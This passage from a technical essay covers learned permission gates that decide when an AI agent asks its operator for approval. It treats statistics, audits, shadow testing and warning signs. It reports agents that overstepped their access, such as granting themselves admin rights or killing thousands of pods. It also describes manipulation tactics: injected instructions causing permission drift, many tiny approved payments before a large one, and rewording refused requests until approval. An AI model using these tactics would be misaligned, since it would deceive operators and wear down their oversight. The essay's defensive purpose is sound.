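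The obvious remedy is to cap the threshold, but a gate should do this only on the permissive side. *Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback* (Gollapudi, Kollias and colleagues, 2026) warns against caps because a capped rule loses the record of errors it hasn't yet compensated for and can drift away from its target permanently. The paper's goal is an error rate that matches the target from both sides, while a gate only needs to stay below it. A cap on the permissive side only discards credit for past good behaviour, so the upper limit on errors still holds. On the strict side, the gate should follow the paper's solution and leave the threshold uncapped while taking an action that can't fail, which for a gate means asking about everything until the threshold recovers.

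#### When most outcomes are missing

The basic rule needs $e$ for every action, which a gate doesn't have. A gate that audits at random can update only after audits and divide each step by the query probability $p$, as in *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (2025). With 1% audits and $\eta$ = 0.01, a false allow found in an audit lowers the threshold by 0.99. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) gives a bound of $B/(\eta T) + 1/(pT)$ for this case. In the example, that allows an excess of 11 percentage points after one week and 0.2 percentage points after a year. In the paper's simplest method for handling late answers, the system ignores them and divides by the probability of an immediate answer. This works for a gate only if operators approve as quickly as they reject.

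*Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) studies a system that learns the correct answer only when it declines to decide. The system starts with a list of possible rules, asks at random at a rate $p$ when the rules disagree, and removes any rule that an answer proves wrong. A bad rule makes about $1/p$ mistakes before the system catches it, or 100 at a 1% rate. Halving the mistakes roughly doubles the extra questions, and the paper proves that no method can do fundamentally better. This approach has a weakness for a gate, because one careless rejection permanently removes a good rule, and enough careless rejections leave only the rule that always asks.

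Complaints and undos have the opposite pattern, because they arrive only after an action has run. Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, handle this case for a language model that can decline to answer. Their method uses the order of the thresholds to learn more from each outcome. If an answer was wrong, every threshold that would have let it through would have made the same error. With a 10% limit on errors among the answers given, the error rate was 7.0% when a fifth of the questions came from the harder of two datasets, but 13.8% when four fifths did.

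| Method | Feedback it needs | Changes it allows | Main problem for a gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps divided by the query probability | Random audits at a known rate | Any, on average | Slow, with large jumps |
| Gangrade and colleagues | An answer whenever it asks | Any, including reactions to its decisions | Careless rejections remove good rules |
| Skalse and colleagues | An answer whenever it asks | Any, if fixed in advance | Loose bounds for years |
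| Lee and colleagues | An outcome whenever it acts | Any, including reactions to its decisions | Silence after an action isn't an outcome |

Random audits with scaled steps seem the most practical choice, provided the operator answers them carefully. Wang and colleagues show that the bias grows with the difference between the two kinds of wrong report. If the target is 1% and the operator mistakenly rejects 1% of good actions, those mistakes alone account for the whole 1%, and the gate keeps tightening until it runs almost nothing.

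### How autonomy hides its own mistakes

As the operator approves actions, the gate runs more of them without asking, so it collects fewer of the labels that could expose a mistake. One inattentive month is enough to start this loop. Suppose the operator catches 13.6% of objectionable actions that month and never rejects an acceptable one. In the middle band, where the true objection rate is 4%, the logged rate is then 0.5%. With a 1% threshold, the gate starts running the whole band without asking, and questions drop from 1,000 a week to 100.

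At first, the number of objectionable actions that run rises only from 66 to 71 a week, because the operator was already approving most of them. Later, the operator is rested and would reject every objectionable action they were shown. If the gate still asked about the middle band, nine objectionable actions a week would get through. Instead, 45 do, and the log contains no new answers about the 36 that the operator would have stopped. Meanwhile, the deployment looks better because there are fewer interruptions and hardly any rejections outside the high band.

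Requiring more than ordinary approvals before widening the gate's autonomy breaks the loop. Ordinary approvals can be used to identify a candidate for automatic approval, and random checks that the operator answers carefully can then be used to confirm or reject it. The checks have to continue after the gate's autonomy widens.

### Manipulating what the gate learns

An attacker can target the learning itself. Brian Sathianathan, chief technology officer of Iterate.ai, told Help Net Security that hidden instructions in a PDF or a tool's description could gradually shift what an agent considers necessary data. The permission system would then follow the attacker's preferences while appearing to follow the user's. He calls this permission drift. His warning doesn't describe a measured attack, but it is plausible. If a kind of payment has an estimated objection rate of 4%, based on evidence worth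 50 observations, 150 approvals lower it to 1%. An injected instruction could make the agent propose 150 tiny payments to a new supplier, all harmless enough to approve, before proposing a large one.

Using the amount of money as a feature gives some protection, and the learner can add more by limiting how much it learns from any one task, document or recipient. Sathianathan's advice is stricter: "You can't let the permission system learn from unvetted data." For a gate, that would mean leaving out answers from any session in which the agent read untrusted text, which could be most sessions. Limiting the influence of those answers is probably more realistic.

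Even without an attacker, the agent can learn to get requests approved. If it remembers which wording worked, or if its developers train it on completed tasks, reassuring descriptions will become more common. The agent can also get a bad action approved by rewording the request repeatedly. An operator who catches a bad action half the time will approve at least one of five rewordings 97% of the time, if each look is independent. The gate should therefore use the tool call's arguments to write the approval prompt itself and to compute its features, and it should treat close variants of a refused action as refused for the rest of the task.

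The method by Lee and colleagues allows for an agent that adapts to the gate, while the one by Skalse and colleagues does not. Lee and colleagues tested theirs with an AI opponent that could see past decisions. The opponent began with hard questions, which made the system cautious, and then mixed in easy ones to make it less cautious. Over 15,000 questions, the system kept its error rate below the 20% limit. But it got feedback on every answer it gave, and a gate would get far less feedback.

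### Safeguards for each update

Some denial rules should stay outside the learned part, so that no number of approvals can weaken them. Sathianathan makes this point about regulated industries, where compliance rules must override learned patterns even if the user would prefer otherwise. The learner also shouldn't be able to edit the fixed rules, the minimum rate of random checks, or the log.

The gate should be quicker to start asking about a kind of action than to stop. If an unwanted action costs 200 dollars and a question costs 2, one false allow costs as much as 100 needless questions. After a confirmed false allow, the gate can immediately start asking about similar actions again, and it should stop only after fresh random checks and with the operator's agreement. It should not start asking about other kinds of actions, since one bad file edit doesn't justify asking about 9,000 low-band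 actions a week.

Learned permissions should also expire. If a gate has 50 of them and each lasts ten weeks, five come up for renewal every week, and asking three questions about each would use 15 of a weekly budget of 150 questions. Three answers are enough to reveal a complete change of mind, and if the operator now rejects half of such actions, at least one of the three will be a rejection 88% of the time. Three answers would usually miss a rise in the rejection rate to 10%, so the random checks are still needed. A permission should end immediately when there is a new version of the agent or the tool.

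Rollback requires keeping every earlier set of weights, thresholds and rules, along with the labels used to fit it. When an alarm goes off, the gate can return to the last certified version within seconds. That version may also be wrong if the operator has changed, so until new checks arrive, the gate should apply the stricter of the two versions' decisions to each action. After manipulation, the learner also has to remove the suspect labels, or the next refit will learn from them again.

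## Checking whether the learned gate is better

A gate that runs every action without asking agrees with 97% of the answers Claude Code users give to permission prompts, because users approve that many. A learned gate that agrees with only 95% of them could still be much safer. Accuracy can even rank gates in the wrong order. The table compares four gates in the deployment with 10,000 actions a week, assuming the operator answers carefully:

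| Gate | Accuracy of its own decisions | False allows per 100 actions run | Questions per 100 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs everything | 99.25% | 0.75 | 0 |
| Runs the low and middle bands, blocks the high band | 98.85% | 0.45 | 0 |
| Runs the low and middle bands, asks about the high band | 99.55% | 0.45 | 1 |
| Runs the low band, asks about the other two | 99.90% | 0.10 | 10 |

Blocking the high band lowers accuracy because it stops 70 acceptable actions along with 30 unwanted ones. But if an unwanted action costs 200 dollars and a needless block costs 20, blocking the band saves 4,600 dollars a week.

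A gate that is accurate on answered prompts may also be less accurate on actions nobody asked about. Schubert and colleagues' tests of heart models show that this can depend on what the model predicts. Among untested patients, models trained on conditions visible on a heart trace scored 0.68 to 0.71, where guessing scores 0.5. A model trained on unstable angina, which can leave the trace normal, scored 0.31. Similarly, a gate may predict objections to irreversible actions well but fail on objections that depend on something its features don't record, such as the operator's plans for the day.

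### What to report

The two most useful figures are false allows per action run and questions per hundred actions. An evaluation should include both, because a gate can easily improve one by making the other worse. If the gate blocks actions, the evaluation should also include the number of acceptable actions it blocks.

False allows don't include objectionable actions that the operator approves by mistake. If the operator misses 86.4% of the objectionable actions they review, as Anthropic's testers did, the last gate in the table has nine false allows a week, but another 57 objectionable actions run with the operator's approval. The report should also estimate these mistaken approvals.

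Both figures also need a breakdown by severity. The 0–10 scale that Anthropic used to re-grade sessions is a reasonable model. A 0 is a fully reversible action in the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file. A 7 is damage to a production system, such as deleting rows from its database, and a 10 is irreversible harm to the whole company, such as leaking all its source code.

Every figure needs a confidence interval, especially in the severe classes. If 0.8% of audited actions are irreversible, 12 weeks at 40 audits a week include only about four of them. With no objections among those four, the true objection rate could still be as high as 53%, which a bare "0%" would hide. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a 0% without a denominator or a rounding rule doesn't even establish that the count was zero.

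A large number of trials can also mislead if they aren't independent. Anthropic commissioned a test in which Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts got past the latest Claude models in auto mode. If all 720 trials were independent, the true success rate for such attacks would be below 0.42% at 95% confidence. If repeats of a scenario always end the same way, there are effectively only 72 trials, and the upper bound rises to 4.1%. Similarly, ten audited file edits from the same task provide less evidence than ten from different tasks.

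### No objections in 90 audits

If the operator approves all 90 low-band actions audited in a week, the upper 95% bound on the band's objection rate is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/90} = 3.3\%$$

or about 295 of the 9,000 weekly actions, when the truth is 9. The same formula appears in *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies control policies learned by trial and error. More audits narrow the bound, but they also make it likelier that the operator finds something to reject:

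| Low-band audits | Chance of no objections | Bound on weekly false allows if there are none | Typical number of objections | Bound with that number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 91% | 295 | 0 | 295 |
| 300 | 74% | 89 | 0 | 89 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 27 | 1 | 43 |
| 3,000 | 5% | 9 | 3 | 23 |
| 9,000 | 0.01% | 3 | 9 | 16 |

At 25 low-band audits a week, 300 audits take 12 weeks and 3,000 take more than two years. An operator with a single deployment can therefore show fairly soon that its low band isn't terrible, but will probably never be able to show that only nine actions a week are objectionable.

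A clean result still provides some evidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) measures the strength of evidence by how much a result changes the odds between two possible rates. Suppose the low band's objection rate is either 1% or 0.1%. Ninety clean audits cut the odds of the higher rate by a factor of about 2.3, while one objection among the 90 multiplies them by about 4.5. If the two possible rates are instead 0.2% and 0.1%, 90 clean audits change the odds by a factor of only 1.1.

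A low objection rate also doesn't show whether the operator has seen every kind of bad action. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) bounds the chance of encountering a new type of failure, using the number of types that have appeared exactly once. A common estimate of this chance is that number divided by the number of trials. If five kinds of objection each occur once in 1,000 audits, the estimate is that roughly 0.5% of future actions will be objectionable in a new way.

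#### Pooling weeks and deployments

Pooling 12 weeks at 90 audits a week gives 1,080 audits with about one objection, which lowers the bound to around 40 actions a week. The gate can change during those weeks, because the current version can rescore the old audits, but the agent, its tools and the operator have to stay the same. If the true objection rate jumps from 0.1% to 1% in the last week, the 12-week average rises only to 0.18%, so the report should show the latest weeks separately.

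A vendor can collect audits much faster by pooling deployments. Fifty deployments with 90 audits each provide 4,500 in a week. But if 49 of them have an objection rate of 0.1% and one has 5%, the average is only 0.2%, even though the unusual operator gets 450 false allows a week. That operator's own 90 audits would almost certainly reveal the problem, but if the rate were 1%, they would miss it 40% of the time. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns that statistical certificates for agents depend on assumptions about transferring evidence, and that audits don't test these assumptions. Pooling assumes that operators are alike, which conflicts with the reason for learning each operator's preferences separately.

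### Running the new gate silently

In shadow mode, both gates score every proposed action, but only the old gate's decision takes effect. The system logs the new gate's decisions so that the operator can see how many questions it would have asked and on which actions the two gates disagree.

Only the actions on which the two gates disagree matter for the comparison. Suppose the old gate runs the 900 middle-band actions each week and the new one would ask the operator about them. Comparing the gates' false-allow rates of 0.45% and 0.10% with separate random audits would take about 3,500 audits per gate. Sampling only from the middle band takes far fewer. If the operator rejects 4 of 90 sampled actions, the new gate would prevent about 40 false allows a week (95% interval 11 to 99) but ask 900 more questions.

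The opposite change is easier to judge. If the old gate asks about actions in the middle band and the new gate would run them, the log already contains the operator's answers. A careful operator would have rejected 36 of the 900 actions, so the new gate would add 36 false allows.

Evidence about harm is missing for the actions the old gate stopped. D'Amour explains that the comparison therefore gives only a range, whose width depends on the share of cases the old system refused and the new one would accept. If that share is 0.5% of actions, the new gate's error rate could be anywhere from 0.5 percentage points lower than the old gate's, if none of those actions are harmful, to 0.5 points higher, if all of them are.

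#### What happens after a refusal

Silent running becomes unreliable after the first disagreement in a task, because the agent would have reacted to the new gate's decision. To measure how much this matters, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, logged 7,200 runs of an agent in a sandbox that allowed every command. They then asked how often harm would occur under two gates that refuse risky commands and let the agent try something else. One gate would have refused at least one command in 14% of the runs, and the other in 41%.

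| Share of runs with harm | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Range the log allows | 24.4–34.5% | 10.0–45.1% |
| Refusal treated as the end of the run | 24.5% | 10.0% |
| Log plus reruns from just before the first refusal | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Live test | 28.8% | 16.5% |

The limit for approving a gate was 25%. Treating a refusal as the end of the run would have led to approving gate 1, which failed the live test. The reruns led to the right decision for both gates and used 15% as many agent calls as testing both gates live.

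Operators can use this method if they can restore the agent's files and context to an earlier point. Emails and payments can't be undone this way, so testing them requires simulated recipients. The log also has to record when harm occurred. Without those times, Zhao and colleagues couldn't tell whether stopping a run would have prevented the harm, and the lowest harm rate they could certify for one gate rose from 6.4% to 15.9%.

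Old logs help much less with a new agent. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the model, the new one reproduced none of 99 logged runs. Telling the agent about the gate also made it give up more often than expected from the logs. They tested two fairly small open-weight models and used a fixed program to decide what counted as harm, so their rates are weak evidence of how often a real operator would object.

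### Reweighting logged decisions

The labels collected by the old gate can also be used to test many new thresholds at once. To estimate how many false allows a threshold would produce, the learner takes the rejected actions that the new gate would run and adds up one over the logged query probability of each. In the earlier week with 280 labels, the estimate for a threshold that runs the low and middle bands is 0 × 100 + 4 × 10 = 40 false allows, close to the true 45. When many thresholds are compared, the best result will be partly due to luck, so the chosen threshold needs a final check on labels that weren't used to choose it.

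The method fails for actions the old gate never sent to the operator, and it can be badly wrong when the log doesn't include the reason an action was sent. It also works poorly for whole tasks. If the old gate had a 10% chance of sending the action to the operator at each of three steps, it sent all three in only one task in 1,000, and that task would have to represent the other 999.

Errors in the probabilities multiply in the same way. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) shows that if unrecorded factors influence every decision in a sequence, the bias can grow exponentially with the length of the sequence. A 10% error at each of 20 steps can compound to a factor of 6.7. Reweighting is therefore best for judging single actions, and Zhao's reruns are better for whole tasks.

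### Comparing reviewers and live gates

An older method avoids estimating these probabilities by using differences between reviewers. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, called it contraction and developed it for decisions such as bail, where a court learns whether a defendant returns only if the judge releases them. For a gate with several reviewers, it works like this:

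1. Find the most lenient reviewer. Suppose this person approved 950 of 1,000 prompts and 20 of the approved actions caused harm.
2. Decide what share of prompts the new gate should approve, such as 90%.
3. Sort the 950 approved actions by the new gate's risk score and remove the riskiest 50, leaving 900.
4. Count the harmful actions that remain. If 12 of the 20 were among those removed, 8 remain, for a harm rate of 0.8% of all prompts.

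A human reviewer who also approves 90% but lets through harm on 1.5% of prompts would do worse than the new gate. The comparison is fair only if reviewers get prompts at random, since a reviewer who gets the easy ones will look lenient and safe. The method can't test a gate that approves more than the most lenient reviewer does. It also assumes that the gate would refuse most of what that reviewer refused, because nobody knows what the refused actions would have done. A deployment with only one operator can't use the method.

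A live trial needs fewer assumptions. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show that randomly assigning cases to two live systems gives an unbiased estimate of the difference in their error rates, even though the outcomes of refused cases stay unknown. Suppose each gate is randomly assigned 1,000 actions. The old gate runs 900, of which 9 are harmful, and the new one runs 950, of which 10 are harmful. The new gate therefore runs one more harmful action and 49 more harmless ones. Random assignment gives both groups about the same number of harmless actions, so the new gate must refuse about 49 fewer of them.

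Ben-Michael and colleagues used this method in a Wisconsin county where judges saw an algorithm's risk assessment in a random selection of bail hearings. Seeing it didn't make the judges' decisions more accurate, and following the algorithm alone would have made them worse.

The trial should assign whole tasks to each gate, because one decision affects the agent's next action. The method assumes that cases don't affect one another, which is hard to ensure when the same operator answers questions from both gates. If the new gate asks many more questions, the operator will be more tired when the old gate asks one. *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (2024) gives a medical example of this problem, where testing one patient affects whether another gets the disease. Assigning whole days to each gate reduces the problem but leaves fewer units to compare.

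### Planted actions

A developer can use planted actions to test both the operator and the gate. To test the gate, the developer gives it actions it should stop, without running them, and counts how many it stops. The operator doesn't have to review these actions, so the test set can include thousands of rare and severe cases.

Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI combine the two kinds of evidence. On real internal traffic, their reviewer approved 99.1% of requests to leave the sandbox. They measured safety on artificial cases because real traffic contains too few dangerous ones. The reviewer stopped 90.3% of the cases in which the agent went too far on its own. It stopped 99.3% of attacks through hidden instructions when the test covered three kinds of attack, but 90.2% when the test also covered destructive deletions and data tampering. The result therefore depends heavily on what the test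 set includes. Many of the extra misses were cases the reviewer rated too minor to stop.

A gate's catch rate on planted actions can differ from its catch rate on real ones because the mix of actions may differ. Suppose a gate catches 95% of blatant deletions and 20% of unwanted emails. If deletions make up 90% of the planted actions but only 20% of the real objectionable ones, and the rest are emails, the gate catches 87.5% of the planted actions and 35% of the real ones. Anthropic gives a similar warning about its classifier, whose miss rate on artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7% after improvements. Apollo Research, a safety company, designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so the error rate on normal traffic could be quite different.

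Planted actions are more useful for comparing two versions of a gate. Part of the set should stay hidden from the developers, as part of Apollo's did. On Apollo's hidden attacks, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of the ones it had caught. Comparing only the overall catch rates would have hidden these new misses.

The choice of test matters more than the number of tests. Kaur calculates that one clean trial can provide as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts if a risky system fails it 90% of the time and a safe one only 10%. A test provides no evidence if both systems fail it equally often. For a learned gate, good tests include actions that this operator has ruled out but most operators accept.

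### Simpler gates it has to beat

Learning from one operator is worthwhile only if the learned gate beats simpler gates on the same audited actions and with the same number of questions. The number of questions must match because a gate could otherwise do better just by referring more questions to the operator.

The shipped default needs no labels and works from the first day. The vendor can test it on far more users than any single deployment has, and an operator's fatigue doesn't change its behaviour. It is probably the best choice for a short project or an agent that does ordinary work. But operators turn off defaults that don't suit them. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

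Ask-on-first-use suits an agent that repeats a small set of actions, and the operator can see which earlier answer the agent is reusing. It works badly when the important details change each time, because approval of one payment is weak evidence that the operator would approve the next.

Written rules are best for things the operator is sure about. They apply before there is any data, an auditor can read them, and careless approvals can't weaken them. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that their AI reviewer can assess more situations than rules can, but less predictably, and they don't expect such reviewers to provide firm guarantees. Rules fail mainly when operators write them too broadly or don't foresee a case.

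The strongest alternative to the learned gate is a single capable reviewer shared by all operators. It can read the whole command and the user's request, and it improves whenever the vendor improves the underlying model. Anthropic describes three actions its classifier stopped inside the company. The agent tried to publish an internal report on a public site, to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (small groups of software containers), and to give itself full administrative control when the task needed only read access to billing. Almost any operator would object to all three. If most serious mistakes are like these, a shared reviewer will catch them without learning anything about the individual operator.

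A learned gate can help most with actions that reasonable operators disagree about, such as refunds, emails and edits to shared documents. It can also adjust only the threshold of a shared reviewer, which takes far fewer labels than learning every weight.

#### Evidence for learning from each operator

The best evidence with real people comes from the data-sharing study by Wu and colleagues and the phone study by Wijesekera and colleagues. In both, adding a person's own earlier answers made predictions much more accurate. People evidently differ in ways a model can learn from a few answers. But neither study tested approvals of an agent's actions or compared the learner with a strong shared reviewer.

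Ou modelled approvals of an agent's actions, and the learned gate asked about 1.8 times fewer questions than one that always asks. But the operator was simulated, and always asking is an easy baseline to beat. Ou also found no public dataset that records one supervisor's decisions over time. The closest, R-Judge, contains logs of agents' behaviour that people labelled safe or unsafe, but each label is a single general judgement. Two larger collections, Agent-SafetyBench and ToolEmu, use labels from automated judges.

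Each deployment therefore needs its own comparison, but data from one deployment may not be enough to show which gate is better. Suppose 600 answers over 12 weeks include 40 rejections. The learned gate catches six that the shared reviewer misses, and the shared reviewer catches two that the learned gate misses. If the gates were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur 29% of the time. A vendor could get a clearer answer by turning on learning in a random half of several hundred deployments and comparing the two halves.

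### Warning signs

The audits should continue even after the learned gate proves better. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) studies a decision-maker that sees an outcome only after accepting a case. The best policy may eventually stop accepting cases, and so stop learning, if future results count for less than present ones, but it always keeps some chance of accepting if only the long-run average matters. A gate gets its labels by asking the operator, so a deployment meant to run for years should always keep some chance of asking.

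Everyday signals can point to trouble between audits. OpenAI monitors how often its reviewer steps in, its approval and rejection rates, the delay it adds, how often users override it, and which commands it flags most. A change in any of these can have several causes:

| Warning sign | Likely causes | First check |
|---|---|---|
| Rejections nearly stop | The operator approves without reading, or the gate no longer asks about risky actions | Plant a few prompts the operator should reject, and audit the kinds of action that recently became automatic |
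| Random audits find nothing for months | The band is safe, or the operator is clicking through the audits | Have the operator carefully review a small sample again |
| The number of audits doesn't match the logged probabilities | A rule runs before the lottery, or prompts expire unanswered | Compare expected and actual audits for each tool |
| Undos and complaints rise while estimated false allows stay flat | Some actions can't be audited, or the agent's work has changed | Look up the query probability of each action the operator undid |
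| A weight turns negative or jumps after an update | An unrecorded reason for asking, or a few careless answers | Refit without the newest labels and read the reasons for asking |
| The operator writes broad allow rules or switches the gate off | Too many needless questions | Count questions and rejections for each kind of action |
| The new gate did well in silent running but badly live | The agent reacts to refusals, or extra questions tire the operator | Compare the tasks only up to the first disagreement |
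| The gate catches nearly all planted actions but incidents continue | The tests are too blatant, or the learner has trained on them | Build new tests from recent incidents and keep them out of the training data |
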